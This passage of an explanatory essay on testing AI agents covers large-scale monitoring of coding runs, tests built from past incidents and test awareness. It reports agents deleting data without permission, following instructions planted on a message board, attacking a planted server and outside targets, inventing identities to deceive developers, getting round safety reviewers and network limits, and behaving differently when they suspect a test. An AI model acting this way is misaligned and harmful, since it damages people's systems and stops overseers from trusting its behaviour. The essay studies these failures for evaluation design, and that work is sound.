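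For a much larger test, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra write a new one, while another model simulated the tools. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged none of Astra's turns as part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, such plans could still appear in up to one turn in 18,000, or more if the monitor missed some.

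Resampling only the last turn makes a large test practical, but Astra did not produce the earlier part of each run, so the test would miss a bad habit that builds up over Astra's own run. The test could also show problems that Astra would not have in its own runs, since Menon and colleagues found that some models drift when they continue another model's transcript.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists its long-context and multi-agent tests under capabilities. The multi-agent tests include a web search test and ProgramBench. Kumari reports that Google combines automated safety tests with manual attempts to break its models, and assesses content safety separately from advanced capabilities.

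### Which tests involve several agents

In August 2026 Anderson wrote that the only multi-agent tests in developers' system cards were Vending-Bench Arena, where Claude formed cartels, and some basic capability tests in the Opus 5 card. That list was already incomplete. *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (dave-engineer, 2025) describes a search test in which Opus 4.5 directed other models. Anthropic also reported a multi-agent search test for Opus 4.6, which scored 86.57 per cent with several agents and 83.73 per cent with one.

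These additions also test capability, so they do not weaken Anderson's main complaint that developers do not measure how groups tend to behave. OpenAI's card for Astra, published a week later, goes further. In one test, an agent with a browsing task cannot reach the internet but finds a message board where other agents seem to have left instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of samples and followed the instructions in 52 per cent. Astra engaged with the board in 27 per cent and never followed the instructions.

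But OpenAI wrote the messages in advance, so no other agent could reply, change its position or recruit a third. The test measures whether one agent follows instructions from agents it doesn't know. What happened in July after one agent answered another was more dangerous, and testing for that requires a group of agents interacting live.

### Tests built from past failures

The message board test is one of several that OpenAI based on its own incidents. Another uses the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. It adds a poorly protected server that holds a copy of the flag and that the agent has no permission to attack. An agent that cannot solve its task can therefore cheat, as the agents did in July. The table compares the two models on this test and two other tests of restrictions, all at the highest reasoning effort.

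| What the agent did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by Codex's automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or a denial of access | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the planted server | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI says that it built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, and that it did not design any training tasks to imitate the third. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come from practice on the same tests. OpenAI also reports that, in its earlier work on a long-running internal model, improving the model's results on tests drawn from real failures led to safer behaviour in use, though it gives no figures.

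The weakness of this method is that no one can write a test for a failure until someone has seen it, and even then the test may come late. For example, OpenAI's staff have noticed agents contacting other agents that the same user is running in Codex, but OpenAI says none of its published measurements cover this yet.

A good result on one such test may not carry over to a similar situation. Astra never attacked the planted server in OpenAI's own test. Britain's AI Security Institute then put the same model in a simulated hacking challenge where earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be open by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 samples. In some, it invented identities to deceive developers and get harmful code into an open-source project. An explicit ban on internet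 access reduced the number of samples with malicious actions to 2 of 500.

The institute based its test on recent attacks by AI models on open-source projects. Anderson describes one from the institute's own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of a real project to accept malicious code. Anthropic may also have drawn on such incidents. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi lists a section in Anthropic's November 2026 card on whether the model publishes harmful content to public package registries. When evaluators share incidents, they can test for failures they have not had.

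### Staged release and outside evaluators

A staged release can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. The developer first gives access to a few users, monitors every run and widens access if nothing serious happens. For Astra, OpenAI required alignment tests before any internal use, then a period of restricted access before more staff could use the model as a coding agent.

Real use also produces far more runs than a test can. While monitoring Opus 5 inside the company, Anthropic found that the model occasionally tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to access a service illegitimately. Together, these attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. A test of 1,000 similar completions would have had less than a 10 per cent chance of catching one.

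But an agent in real use can do damage before anyone stops it, even before its model is released. In July, most of the attackers ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to publish. OpenAI now plans alignment tests throughout a model's life, including for models it uses only internally. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, and an alert would have prevented the breach only if the team had stopped the run, which the staff on duty in June had decided was unnecessary.

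Outside evaluators have less reason than a model's developer to judge it leniently, and they can compare models from different companies. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measured how often models cheated to get a good score in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Gray Swan funds its public assessments itself and draws its own conclusions.

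However, testers often have access to a model for only a short time. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. That leaves little time for runs that last for days, let alone for repeating them.

Regulators could require longer tests. Anthropic says its compliance framework sets out how it assesses and reduces systemic risks under rules such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its summary of the framework in the Opus 5 card does not mention the length of runs or groups of agents, so it is unclear from the summary whether these rules require tests of either. The British institute's work shows that a public body can design its own tests, but its findings on Astra do not bind developers.

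### Models that suspect a test

All these results are weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning referred to a possible evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high level of reasoning effort and in 50.6 per cent at the maximum. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

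Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in half of its runs and always behaves well in those. Then only 150 of 300 clean runs are evidence about its behaviour in real use, and they rule out only rates of misbehaviour above 2 per cent, instead of 1. The problem is worse if the model is most suspicious in the scenarios that tempt it most, because the informative runs then come from scenarios with little temptation.

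OpenAI tried to correct for this in its simulation of past coding tasks. Astra showed signs of suspicion in 9.6 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8 per cent, compared with 0.76 per cent of the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol.

This correction only catches suspicion that a model writes down, and Astra has unusual control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. Among passages of similar length, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time and Sol 16.1 per cent.

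Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. In the British test, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it rightly believes are fake, the 60 attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But it would still be dangerous if it sometimes mistook real targets for fake ones. In earlier incidents, other developers' models overstepped after wrongly deciding that parts of a real environment were simulated.

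The longer a test runs, the harder it is to keep the simulation convincing. If each simulated reply has a 1 per cent chance of giving the test away, an agent has an 87 per cent chance of noticing within 200 rounds. In a group, one agent that notices could tell the others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also says that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts, and may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

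### A test for the payment job

For the payment job, a tester could replace the live customer database with a decoy of invented records and see whether any agent connects to it. Six conditions seem worth varying.

| Condition | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Length of the run | 50, 200 or 1,000 rounds |
| Where the rule about the database appears | Standing instructions, opening request, or a message halfway through |
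| Number of compactions | None, two or ten |
| Number of agents | One, five or 50 |
| Shared storage that agents can write to | Absent or present |
| Legitimate way to finish | Available, or blocked because the test copy fails |

Testers have to vary the number of compactions separately from length. They can change the threshold at which the software summarises, or insert a prepared summary. The software should otherwise match the product. With Astra, for example, OpenAI introduced a new way for Codex to preserve and retrieve context when the window fills, so testers who relied on ordinary summaries would be testing a different system.

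Testing every combination would take 324 set-ups and, at 300 runs or group trials each, 97,200 in total. Changing one condition at a time from a standard set-up takes 11 set-ups and 3,300 trials, but it misses failures that occur only when two conditions are combined. In July the agents had both impossible tasks and a store where they could leave messages, so the tester should add that combination and any others that past incidents suggest. Replaying a single moment many times could show, with little compute, which settings to test with full runs.

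Besides counting connections to the decoy, the tester should record the round in which the first one happened and whether the rule was still in that agent's context. If the rule was there, the agent ignored it, and the developer needs to change the model's training. If the rule was missing, it was left out of the summary or the brief, and pinning it may be enough. The tester should also record whether any agent told the user that the test copy had failed, and how often agents refused legitimate work, since an agent that does nothing would never connect to the database.

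For a group, the tester needs to know how many agents followed the first one and how long it took. Running the same group with its messages blocked would show how much of this came from communication. Agents that can talk to one another are not independent, so a group of 50 counts as one trial of group behaviour. Even after 300 trials without a break-in, which would take 15,000 agent runs, up to one group in 100 might still break into the database.
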